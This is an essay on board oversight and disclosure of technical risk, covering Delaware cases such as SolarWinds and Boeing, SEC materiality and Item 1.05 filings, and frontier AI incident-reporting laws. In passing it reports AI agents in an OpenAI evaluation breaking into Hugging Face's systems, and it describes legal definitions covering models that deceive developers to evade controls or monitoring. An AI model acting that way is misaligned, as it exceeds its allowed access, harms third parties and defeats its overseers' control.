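SolarWinds's directors knew much less. The company listed its shares in October 2018 and learned of the Russian attack 26 months later. According to the complaint, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in that time. Neither of the two committees responsible for cybersecurity reported on it to the board.

The only briefing that both sides agreed had happened was in February 2019, when executives spoke to the nominations and governance committee. They stressed how serious an attack could be, given SolarWinds's access to its customers' systems. They also said the company had used its incident-handling procedure 94 times in 2018, and that attackers had so far treated it only as a "target of opportunity." A discussion followed, and two months later the committee added cybersecurity to its written duties. It tentatively scheduled another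 session, apparently for January 2020, but that session never took place.

Minutes the company produced late showed that the audit committee had also discussed cybersecurity in April 2020. Glasscock did not decide whether they counted, because they wouldn't have changed the result.

The company had been using the password "solarwinds123" since at least 2017, and an outsider emailed the technology team about it in November 2019. Glasscock called the password "farcical," but nobody alleged that the directors had heard of it, so they couldn't have ignored it in bad faith. A former security strategist's warnings had also reached only executives, and were made before the company was listed. The attack eventually affected up to 18,000 customers and cut the share price by almost 40%.

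The board had an oversight system, since its committees existed, weren't a sham, and one of them had discussed security. Glasscock agreed that security was mission critical for a company that sells online services, and thought a prudent director should have worried about the committees' silence. But poor reporting between a committee and the board is different from a complete failure to arrange any reporting. "Carelessness absent scienter is not bad faith," he wrote, where scienter means knowing that one's conduct is wrong. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in May 2023 in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (Valihura, 2023).

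Directors are most at risk of liability when they have no oversight system at all, as alleged at Blue Bell, or when they receive an unmistakable warning and do nothing. Marriott's directors avoided liability partly because they had heard about problems and seen plans to fix them. SolarWinds's directors also avoided it, in their case partly because they hadn't heard about the company's problems.

### Breaking the law and taking a risk

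Under Delaware law, directors may take business risks, but they may not knowingly let a company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. A company may choose to spend little on security, just as it may open a factory in an unstable country. Shareholders who object can sell their shares or vote out the directors, but judges don't want to decide years later how much the company should have spent.

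It is unclear whether the oversight duty covers pure business risk. Glasscock could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors might be liable for failing to monitor it, but knew of no Delaware case that had gone that far. Marriott and SolarWinds were both victims of outside hackers, and Glasscock also doubted that such a crime was connected closely enough to anything the directors did to make them liable.

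Technical risks can be hard to classify as either business or legal risks. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a later Boeing ruling, quotes a simpler version of the distinction: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." But the FTC expects companies to have "reasonable" security, and engineers can disagree about what is reasonable. The classification also depends on who regulates the company. New York requires the insurers it licenses to fix known vulnerabilities in good time, so an insurer that leaves its claims server unpatched may be breaking the law, while a hotel company with the same server may only be taking a business risk.

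### Would the duty reach AI?

By mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). But shareholders have started to sue elsewhere. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a case in a California federal court accusing Apple's directors and executives of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI. Apple is a California corporation, so the case may do little to clarify directors' oversight duty under Delaware law.

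A shareholder filed a similar suit against 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers on 11 November 2026. The shareholder alleges that Alphabet, Google's parent, trained models on pirated datasets and collected people's voiceprints, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). The shareholder also blames the directors for ignoring red flags as lawsuits piled up, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. These allegations are unproven. Both sets of plaintiffs describe an unlawful business strategy, which makes sense because claims about business risk do so badly. Their complaints are about how the companies got their training data, and don't seem to involve a dangerous model or a worrying test result.

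Laws on frontier AI could expose directors to such suits over safety findings. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. A framework might forbid releasing a model above some capability threshold until certain safeguards are working. If the board sees test results showing that the model has crossed the threshold and that the safeguards aren't ready, but approves the launch anyway, the directors may have knowingly caused the company to break the law, which no charter can excuse. Without such a law, approving the launch would be a business decision, however reckless.

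The cyber rulings offer some support for this argument. Will wrote that corporate governance "must evolve" as the law on cybersecurity develops. Glasscock rejected the SolarWinds claim partly because the SEC's 2018 guidance covered what companies disclosed, not how they protected their systems. A law requiring a developer to follow its own safety rules would cover how the developer acts. Model safety would also be easy to describe as mission critical at a company that sells little except models, just as Clovis depended on one drug.

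I don't want to overstate the effect, since most of the obstacles would remain.

 

Developers write their own frameworks, can revise them, and often leave room for judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient. A board that approves a launch after experts call the safeguards adequate has a good defence even if the experts are wrong. Bongiorno and colleagues also note that companies struggle to monitor AI systems whose workings they can't see, which would make it harder to prove that directors knew about a particular danger.

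The duty also protects the wrong people for this purpose. A derivative suit recovers the company's losses, so harm to outsiders counts only if it comes back to the company through fines, lawsuits or lost business. (OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission on safety questions, but that is a separate duty.)

However, AI may weaken one of the directors' defences. If criminals misuse a model, its developer can argue, as Marriott did, that outsiders committed the crime. That argument is much less convincing when the company's own AI agents do the damage, as when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Such an accident seems closer to a manufacturing failure at Boeing than to the crime against Marriott.

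Companies that only use AI may face a more ordinary legal risk. For example, a bank that screens loan applications with a model already has to obey laws against discrimination in lending. If its directors saw test results showing that the model was illegally rejecting applicants and let the bank keep using it, shareholders could argue that the directors ignored lawbreaking. That is a familiar argument and doesn't require a new AI statute.

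### What Boeing's second case protects

The best evidence that liability will stay rare comes from Boeing. Its directors settled the first case for a $237.5 million payment to the company and many reforms. Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and required much more safety reporting. Oversight suits can therefore change how a board works without a trial.

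In January 2024 a door plug, a panel filling an unused exit, came off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets and had neither recorded the removal nor put the bolts back. Eight people suffered minor injuries.

By then Boeing's directors were discussing safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The directors received reports on defects from the supplier that built the fuselage, the repairs those defects required, and gaps in manufacturing records. Shareholders called these reports "dozens of red flags." Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026, finding that the reports showed an attentive board and contained no warning of continuing lawbreaking or an impending disaster.

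In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues highlight Zurn's agreement with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Their law firm represented Boeing, but *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives a similar reading and describes the ruling as narrower than other recent decisions on when these claims can survive.

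The ruling makes sense, because if shareholders could use every frank report as evidence of disloyalty, directors would have a reason to ask for fewer. But it also means that judges assess whether directors tried to oversee the risk, not whether their decisions made the aircraft safer. A board that receives reports, discusses them and records the discussion is therefore largely protected, whatever it then decides, unless it knowingly permits lawbreaking or ignores a clear warning of disaster.

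### Who gets to see the board's papers

*Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, advises boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, maintain ways to escalate and fix problems, and document their engagement with reported risks as it happens. Following this sensible advice could improve oversight, but it could also do little more than improve the board's minutes.

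Board minutes matter because Section 220 of Delaware's company law lets shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, inspect certain company records before suing. The Marriott fund obtained about 3,000 pages of board-level documents this way, and the Regions plaintiff obtained nearly 20,000 pages. In *Marchand*, the absence of food safety from Blue Bell's board minutes helped the plaintiff, but in the Marriott case, Will drew much of the evidence for dismissing the claim from the board documents.

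Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and they can usually get only a defined set of formal documents, including board and committee minutes and materials given to directors in connection with actions they took. To see anything else, such as emails between managers, a shareholder generally must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

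The change gives companies another reason to keep good minutes, since a company without them may have to hand over messier records. It also makes a finding that never reached the board, such as the email about SolarWinds's password, harder for shareholders to discover. Some board papers may be harder to get too, because the new wording, read literally, covers materials connected to an *action*. A company might argue that it needn't produce a report the directors merely received and noted.

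## How is a finding judged material?

Under securities law, what a company must tell its shareholders depends largely on whether a fact is *material*, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Engineers who find a flaw in a server, or testers who find a dangerous ability in an AI model, usually consider how bad the problem is. Someone else at the company has to decide whether an investor would care, and that judgment can be very different from the technical one.

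### The reasonable investor

The US Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute about what two companies had left out of the documents they sent shareholders before a merger vote. An omitted fact was material if there was a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have thought it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must be likely to alter significantly the "total mix" of information available, but it doesn't have to be one that would change the vote.

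The lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because executives afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information." Directors often complain that their own board papers contain too much trivial information.

Many technical findings concern something that may never happen, and the court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, then accepted an offer from the company it had been talking to. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The court applied the *TSC* test to securities fraud and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

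Basic wanted a simpler rule, under which merger talks would be immaterial until the two sides agreed on price and structure. The court refused, because a rule that is easy for managers to apply can still leave out things investors care about. It also endorsed an earlier judge's view that because a sale is a small company's "death," talks can become material early even though most fail. By the same reasoning, a company can't dismiss a ruinous breach as immaterial just because it is unlikely.

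Mergers are easier to assess than technical risks, though. The court suggested judging the probability of a merger partly by how seriously the people at the top were taking it, using evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to investment banks. This works because a board's interest makes a merger more likely, whereas hackers will use a flaw in a server whether or not the directors have discussed it.

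In 2011, the court rejected another simple rule, proposed by Matrixx, the maker of a cold remedy. Matrixx argued that reports of harm from its product could be material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* describes the ruling as an application of *TSC* and *Basic*. The ruling is relevant to AI, where testers may see a model do something alarming twice in 40 attempts. A listed developer could not safely call that immaterial just because the sample was small.

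A company generally has to disclose a material fact only if a rule requires it or if staying silent would make an earlier statement misleading. The SEC has such a rule for cyber incidents, but none specifically for AI test results.

### Small numbers that matter

Accountants used to have a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts was immaterial unless something egregious, such as self-dealing by executives, lay behind it. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this as a first step but not as a substitute for considering the circumstances. A small error may be material if, for example, it:

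- turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in a trend;
- hides the company's failure to meet analysts' forecasts;
- affects whether the company is complying with regulations or a loan agreement;
- raises executives' pay;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

The bulletin gives the SEC staff's non-binding views on errors in financial statements. One footnote leaves open whether events may be material for non-financial reasons. Its reasoning still works reasonably well for technical findings. Patching the insurer's claims server would cost very little compared with the company's profits. But leaving it unpatched might break New York's rules, and the head of claims might be delaying the patch until the end of the quarter to protect a bonus. Both possibilities make the flaw more serious than the cost of the patch suggests.

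In May 2024, the SEC's staff told companies assessing cyber incidents to also consider harm to their reputation, competitiveness, and relationships with customers and suppliers, as well as the chance of lawsuits or investigations. These are all harms to the company itself, so an incident that harms customers counts on this list to the extent that they leave, sue or complain to a regulator.

### Who decides, and when the clock starts

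The security team usually discovers an incident, but the general counsel or the audit committee decides whether it is material, according to ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website. It recommends that the board or audit committee approve the criteria in advance, so that nobody has to invent them during an attack. The board doesn't have to make the decision itself. The SEC said in 2023 that if a company assigns the decision to a board committee, deliberately holding the meeting later than the members could normally convene would count as unreasonable delay.

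Item 1.05 requires a company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. It can postpone the report if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, as Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity* explains.

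Suppose criminals break in through the insurer's claims server, and the security team notices on Monday the 1st. By Thursday the team knows the criminals have copied medical records. The general counsel meets the finance and claims executives on Tuesday the 9th, and they decide the incident is material. The report is due on Monday the 15th, two weeks after the discovery. Filing it that day complies with the rule, as long as the eight days before the decision were reasonable.

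The insurer had nothing to report under Item 1.05 before the break-in. Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* notes that the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident begins with "an unauthorized occurrence," and a flaw that nobody has used yet isn't one. The server was just as dangerous the week before, when the directors could still have acted, but investors learn of such a risk under Item 1.05 only after it has caused harm.

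Most companies that reported under Item 1.05 in its first year moved faster than the insurer. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review of the filings, found a median of 4.5 business days from detection to disclosure. Nearly half filed within four business days of detecting the incident, as if the deadline ran from detection. Debevoise had already noted in *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) that companies were disclosing incidents faster than they could analyse the financial effects, and advised them to be more cautious.

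### Yahoo and Flagstar

Two SEC cases about older breaches show how the judgement can fail even when staff know the important facts.

In December 2014, Yahoo's security team learned that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, including birth dates and encrypted passwords. The team told senior managers and lawyers. According to the SEC's 2018 order, the managers and lawyers didn't properly investigate the breach or adequately consider whether to tell investors, and Yahoo didn't consult its auditors or outside lawyers about disclosure. For nearly two years, its filings described breaches only as something that might happen. Yahoo announced the theft in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon.

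Verizon later took $350 million off the price. By then Yahoo had disclosed a second, even larger breach, so the discount can't be attributed to the first alone, but it leaves little doubt that the breaches mattered to Verizon. A committee of Yahoo's independent directors concluded that the board hadn't received adequate information about how serious the 2014 breach was. Altaba, the company that remained after the sale, paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC faulted Yahoo's procedures for not ensuring that anyone would assess the security team's reports for disclosure.

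An attack in January 2021 disrupted online and mobile services at Flagstar, a bank, for several days and affected more than a million customers. On 24 January the bank learned that the attackers had taken names, social security numbers and account details. The next day it told investors that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information." It corrected the statement on 9 February, after notifying the customers.

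The people responsible for Flagstar's disclosures received regular updates on the attack. But as Debevoise recounts, the SEC found that the bank's procedures did not explain which factors to consider, who should judge materiality, or how to record the judgement and pass it on. Flagstar settled in December 2024 for $3.5 million, also without admitting or denying the findings.

At Yahoo, the bad news reached executives and lawyers, who didn't do enough with it. Flagstar's decision-makers received information steadily but had no agreed way of using it to make a decision. More reporting alone would not have solved either problem. Each company needed a named person with a duty to decide and record the reasons.

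### What companies reported

Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) describes the first companies to report under Item 1.05 as cautious. They reported quickly and gave few details, and many said that their incident was not material or that they didn't know yet. This was odd, since Item 1.05 is for material incidents, but it made sense for a company that was more afraid of reporting late than of reporting unnecessarily.

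On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, of the SEC's staff, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had judged material. He was worried that investors couldn't tell serious incidents from minor ones if companies reported both there. Companies could report other incidents under Item 8.01. Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* describes that item as an optional heading for events that a company considers important to its shareholders. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* stresses that Gerding's statement wasn't meant to discourage voluntary reports.

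Companies changed their behaviour almost immediately. The table shows how many companies used each heading. The 2024 figures come from the law firm Debevoise, and the 2026 totals come from ComplianceHub's account of an update to Debevoise's tracker.

| Period | Item 1.05 (material) | Item 8.01 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the staff statement of 21 May 2024 | 17 | 6 (from January 2024) |
| From the statement to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 |
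| Running total at 21 May 2026, as reported | 29 | 50 |

Companies were mostly moving doubtful cases to the other heading, so the drop in Item 1.05 filings doesn't mean there were fewer serious attacks. The filings that remained under Item 1.05 became more informative. Of the first 26 companies to use Item 1.05, only seven identified a material impact in their first filing, and five of those seven filed after the statement. Two more identified one later.

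The SEC's staff also sent 14 letters to companies questioning their Item 1.05 filings. The companies included AT&T, which had disclosed in July 2024 that hackers had stolen call and text records covering nearly all of its customers. AT&T said it had not yet determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances, and argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose. The staff disagreed. AT&T's argument reflects a real difficulty, though it sounds like legal hair-splitting. The theft of most customers' phone records is serious even if the company is so large that its accounts barely show the cost.

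If the 2026 count uses the same rules as the earlier one, only three more companies used Item 1.05 in the nearly 17 months after the end of 2024, while 16 more used Item 8.01. That is very few for a country with several thousand listed companies. ComplianceHub suspects that some companies use the voluntary heading to appear open while avoiding a formal judgement. A more innocent explanation is that most incidents turn out to be minor. For example, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide to the filings, Upbound Group reported incidents under Item 8.01 in 2026, called them "not material" on the facts it had, and promised to reassess them if that changed. The counts can't settle the question, because nobody outside a company sees the incidents it judged immaterial and never mentioned.

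The SEC could examine how companies judge materiality, but by May 2026 it had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 report. ComplianceHub thought a case was probable in 2026 or 2027, which seems optimistic because the agency has retreated from enforcing cyber disclosure. The SEC may also leave more to companies' judgement, since the review announced in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) aims to limit required disclosure to material information.

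### When the public bears most of the cost

AT&T's case suggests a larger problem with judging which findings matter from an investor's point of view. In a hypothetical example, testers at a company conclude that one of its products has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in harm. The company would bear $2 billion of the cost through fines, settlements and lost business, and everyone else would bear the other $18 billion.

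Multiplying the loss by its probability gives the expected cost, which is the average yearly cost over a very long period. A safeguard that eliminated the risk would cost the company $5 million a year.

| | For the company | For society, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the event happens | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected cost per year (0.1% of the loss) | $2 million | $20 million |
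| Expected gain from a $5 million safeguard | –$3 million | +$15 million |

The safeguard is worthwhile for society because it prevents an expected $20 million of harm for $5 million, but the company would lose $3 million a year on it because the risk's expected cost to the company is only $2 million. If the company makes $1 billion in annual profit, that cost is 0.2% of profit, far below the accountants' 5% threshold. An executive could conclude in good faith that the finding is too small for investors to care about, and might then leave it out of the board papers for the same reason.

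The company can't legally stop at this calculation, however. Under *Basic*, probability and magnitude both count, but the court did not say to multiply them and compare the result with a threshold. Many investors would worry more about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 billion, which is two years of profit, than about a certain bill for $2 million, although the expected cost is the same. A court might agree with them, particularly if the loss could bankrupt the company or if the danger came from the product its future depends on. The annual chance of 0.1% also adds up to about 1% over ten years, and the 0.1% is itself a guess. Nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes like the records insurers have of fires and car crashes, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

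Company size also matters, because shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. A start-up worth $500 million can lose at most $500 million from the same $20 billion disaster. Its expected cost is only $500,000 a year, so it has even less financial reason to pay for the safeguard. But its investors would lose everything, so the risk is more likely to be material to them than to the shareholders of a giant company. The start-up might therefore have to warn its investors about a danger that it has almost no financial reason to prevent.

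Even a finding that passes the test leads only to a warning for investors. They can sell their shares or press the board to act, but they have little financial reason to press for more than the company's own $2 billion justifies. The other $18 billion affects the decision only if courts, regulators or customers make the company pay more of it, or if the directors choose to consider it anyway.

### What sets off a report under AI law

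Lawmakers writing rules for frontier AI listed harmful events that a developer must report to a government body. They mostly did not consider investors. The table compares the main rules with Item 1.05.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | A cyber incident that the company judges material | Four business days after the judgement |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident," including a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
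| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined largely as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's definition covers more than mass casualties. A developer must also report an incident if someone dies or is injured because the developer lost control of a model, or because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Even if no one is hurt, it must report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

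The important advantage of these triggers over the investor test is that harm to outsiders counts in full. A disaster that killed 60 people would be reportable in California even if it cost the developer nothing. In the EU, a single death can be enough. Deaths and damage also leave less room for argument than what a hypothetical investor would think, though lawyers will no doubt argue about whether a model caused a death.

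The deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, while the SEC's four business days run from the company's decision that the incident is material. Taking longer to decide whether an incident is important can therefore delay an SEC filing, but it doesn't give a developer more time under California's rule. The insurer in the earlier example filed two weeks after discovery and still met the SEC's deadline.

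The main weakness of the AI rules is that, like Item 1.05, they mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Several findings that a board would urgently want to know about don't fit California's list:

- **A worrying test result.** A model might show that it could help an amateur build a biological weapon, but nobody has used it to do so.
- **A safeguard that doesn't work.** A red team might get past a model's protections in an afternoon, without any criminal having tried.
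- **Stolen weights.** If thieves copy a model and nobody has been hurt yet, the theft isn't a critical safety incident. The EU's code does ask for a report on serious security breaches of this kind, within five days.
- **Many small harms.** The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion applies to a single incident, so a thousand unrelated injuries might never add up to one.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. California's incident rule did not apply, because this was a test result and there were no victims. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer did have a victim, but it seems to have killed or injured nobody, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. It would probably count as an incident only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, and even then lawyers could argue about whether the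 evaluation was designed to provoke that deception.

A worrying test result may still reach the authorities through routine reports. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The timing of these reports depends on the calendar or the release schedule, however serious the result is. A developer that gets an alarming result the day after sending its quarterly summary could have three months before the next one is due, and the public might first read about the result on the day the model is released.

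## What is lost between the technical team and the boardroom?

A finding usually passes through several people before directors read about it, and each of them shortens it. Translation loss is the information needed for a decision that disappears along the way. It doesn't require anyone to lie. The flaw in the insurer's claims server might rise through the company like this:

| Written by | Text | What has gone |
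|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Anyone on the internet can take over the claims server, which holds two million medical records. Criminals already use this flaw elsewhere. | |
| Security manager | Critical flaw on the claims server (medical records). Patch awaiting a maintenance window. | Criminals are using the flaw, and outsiders can reach the server |
| CISO | One critical patch overdue in claims. Head of claims prefers to wait for quarter-end. | What the server holds |
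| Board paper | 99.6% of critical patches installed on time (green) | Two executives disagree, and somebody has to decide |

Every line is true, and an auditor who checked the board paper would find nothing wrong with it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of a space shuttle and its seven crew in 2003, described how people at NASA abbreviated and simplified information as it rose through the hierarchy, and how weak signals dropped out of memos and presentations. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on an earlier flight and struck a booster rocket. Managers explained this away at the review before the next launch by restating old assessments, and nobody mentioned it at the review before Columbia's launch. Foam then broke off again and fatally damaged Columbia's wing.

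NASA's managers ran spacecraft for a living. Most company directors have much less to go on when they read a technical summary.

### What directors do without expertise

*Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2025, *Management Science*) examines how boards oversee cybersecurity. It draws on 41 interviews with 38 people: 20 directors, 11 executives responsible for security and seven consultants who advise boards. Only five of the 20 directors had cybersecurity expertise, but 17 sat on a committee that oversaw cybersecurity. In three cases the researchers interviewed both a director and an executive who reported to that director, so they could compare the two accounts.

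Directors with and without expertise did much the same things. They received the CISO's reports, attended training, read consultants' reviews and asked questions. But most of the security experts thought the two groups asked very different questions. They said directors without expertise tended to ask something general, such as "How are we doing?", or whether an attack in the news could happen to them. Some relied on lists from professional associations without fully understanding the questions. Several CISOs noticed that boards asked more questions after a famous breach, and some interviewees said the interest then faded.

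A consultant explained that anyone can find a good first question in a beginner's guide. The useful questions follow up on what the CISO has just said. If a director of the insurer asks how patching is going, the answer is that 99.6% of machines are patched. Someone who has run a security team would probably ask which machines are in the other 0.4% and then whether outsiders can reach any of them, which would be enough to find the claims server.

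One of the expert directors persuaded a board to order an independent security review. The other directors first wanted to know what the problem was, and the expert replied that there was no way to know without a review. The company's CISO later admitted that the review, and a proper scale for measuring the security programme, probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. The CISO called the director's intervention a "kick in the ass" and one of the better things that had happened to the team.

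At another company, a director without expertise made a similar effort, meeting the technology executives every two months to go through security in depth, and found it "pretty overwhelming." The company's chief information officer described the meetings as three or four hours of training. The director may eventually become more useful, but in the meantime the executives were spending their time teaching.

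Many boards relied on the CISO not only to explain security but also to tell them what a good security programme looked like, how advanced the company's own should be, and which measures the board ought to see. One CISO gave the directors a list of questions to ask at the CISO's own briefings. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, because the person being supervised sets the terms of the supervision. Boards deferred to CISOs because directors couldn't judge security for themselves. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed this kind of deference on powerful chief executives or on friendships between executives and directors, but CISOs tend to be fairly junior executives, often two or more levels below the chief executive.

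Directors who can't judge a report's content can still judge the person presenting it. One director told Proudfoot and colleagues that managers are "always on audition" and that a board is more or less finished with an issue once the presenter seems credible. An expert director told Lowry and colleagues almost the same thing. People reasonably judge surgeons and car mechanics this way, but it favors confident presenters. Proudfoot and colleagues warn that a mediocre CISO who presents well may reassure a board, while an excellent one who uses jargon may seem incompetent.

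### Sincere but symbolic

Symbolic oversight follows accepted practice but does not test or change what management does. Much of the earlier research treated it as a performance for investors and regulators. Lowry and colleagues concluded that directors without expertise usually believe in it. These directors work hard, do what respected bodies recommend, and think this is enough. The table shows how many people in each group answered yes to three questions, excluding those who expressed no view.

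| Question | Directors without expertise | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect the questions directors ask? | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Is it a concern that CISOs filter their reports? | 4 of 12 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |
| Does effective oversight need expertise? | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

(For directors without expertise, the published percentages on filtering don't match the published counts. The table uses the counts.)

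One director invited the company's CISO to join the interview. Asked whether a cybersecurity expert on the board would improve oversight, the director said, "I don't see how it would." The CISO thought an expert would make oversight deeper and better organised.

Directors who already think their oversight of security is adequate will probably respond to the threat of a lawsuit with more of the same, such as another briefing and fuller minutes. Delaware judges, who ask whether directors tried in good faith, would have little reason to object. If directors were instead only pretending to oversee security, the threat might make them do it properly.

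Directors gave several reasons for not appointing an expert. Candidates are scarce, and a specialist might take up a seat and contribute little on other subjects. The other directors might also rely too heavily on that person. A former CISO's knowledge goes out of date within a few years, and the board can hire consultants instead. "We're in the judgment business, we're not in the expertise business," one director said. These are decent arguments, but the experts said that a board that knows little about security may not know which kind of review to order from consultants, or whether the consultants did it well.

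Boards without a cybersecurity expert were common. Lowry and colleagues checked the shareholder documents of 1,000 US listed companies and found that in 2020, 14.7% disclosed a director with cybersecurity or related experience. In 2025, 27% of S&P 500 directors disclosed cyber expertise. It is unlikely that all of them have run a security team, so companies are presumably counting more general technology experience. Some of the expert directors warned that general technology experience is not the same as cybersecurity expertise.

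The study's evidence is limited. Only five directors were experts, and the researchers found interviewees through earlier interviewees (a snowball sample), which can produce a group of like-minded people. Experts also have an interest in saying that boards need them, as other directors do in denying it. The CISO who admitted needing a push is more convincing than most because the admission is unflattering. But nobody measured whether companies with expert directors suffered fewer breaches, so the interviews can't establish that expertise makes a company safer.

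### Selection and softening

Before a board meeting, staff have to choose which findings to send up, and the people choosing may be the ones those findings would make look bad. Cybersecurity Dive reports a survey by VikingCloud, a security company, in which 48% of 200 security leaders said they had failed to report a "material" incident to executives or the board in the past year. As reasons, 44% cited financial or reputational harm if the incident became public, and 40% said they expected punishment instead of help.

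Those numbers may be less bad than they sound. Scott Kimpel, a securities lawyer, pointed out that the survey never defined a material incident. Many companies' plans also call for telling the board about an incident only in rare circumstances, so some of the 48% may have been following their plans.

*Softening* happens when a finding reaches the board but someone has made it sound less serious. One CISO told Lowry and colleagues about two successive CIOs who did this. The CISO knew the facts in both cases but reported to the CIO, who controlled the slides. The first CIO used board presentations to sell, with the instruction to "paint your performance in the best possible light" at all times, and the board heard that work was on schedule when it wasn't. The second refused to show the board measures that made security spending look inefficient.

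The researchers then asked another 33 CISOs what percentage of CISOs in general filter reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40%, but only 2% of the people invited responded. The question was also about other people's behaviour, so the figure measures what respondents suspect of their profession, not the share of board reports that are misleading.

Security staff in larger surveys also report pressure to downplay or conceal problems. TechRadar's *Many CISOs don't feel they get the right respect from their board* reports that 79% of security leaders in a Trend Micro survey said they had felt pressure to play down the severity of risks. Some had been told they were "nagging" or "overly negative." *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026) describes a Bitdefender survey of 1,200 security and technology staff. About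 half had experienced a breach or other incident in the past year, and 55.2% of those said someone had asked them to keep a breach confidential when they should have disclosed it, up from 42% in 2023.

Trend Micro and Bitdefender both sell security products, and Bitdefender's question covers staying silent with outsiders as well as with the board, so I trust the general picture more than any of the percentages.

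Fear of personal liability could lead CISOs to tell boards too little or too much. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), 78% of 650 CISOs said they were concerned about their own liability for security incidents. After SolarWinds, a worried CISO might avoid putting bad news in writing, or might send the board everything so that nobody could later claim not to have known. Sending everything is more honest, but the board could find the report just as hard to use.

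A briefing can fail to inform directors even if it hides nothing. One expert director said the briefings were either too abstract for the board to grasp or too technical for it to follow. The director declined to guess whether this was deliberate.

### Aggregation and the risk matrix

A company with thousands of findings has to combine them, and combining them hides the exceptions. Averages do this, as the patching figure shows. The risk matrix does too. It sorts risks into coloured boxes on a grid of likelihood and severity.

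*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that these matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the insurer's matrix divides likelihood at 10% a year and severity at $50 million. A risk above both lines is rated high, one above a single line is rated medium, and one below both is rated low.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Expected cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
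| Failed software upgrade | 11% | $51 million | $5.6 million | High |
| Attack through the claims server | 9% | $400 million | $36 million | Medium |
| Fire in the data centre | 1% | $60 million | $0.6 million | Medium |
| Fraud with stolen staff passwords | 9% | $49 million | $4.4 million | Low |
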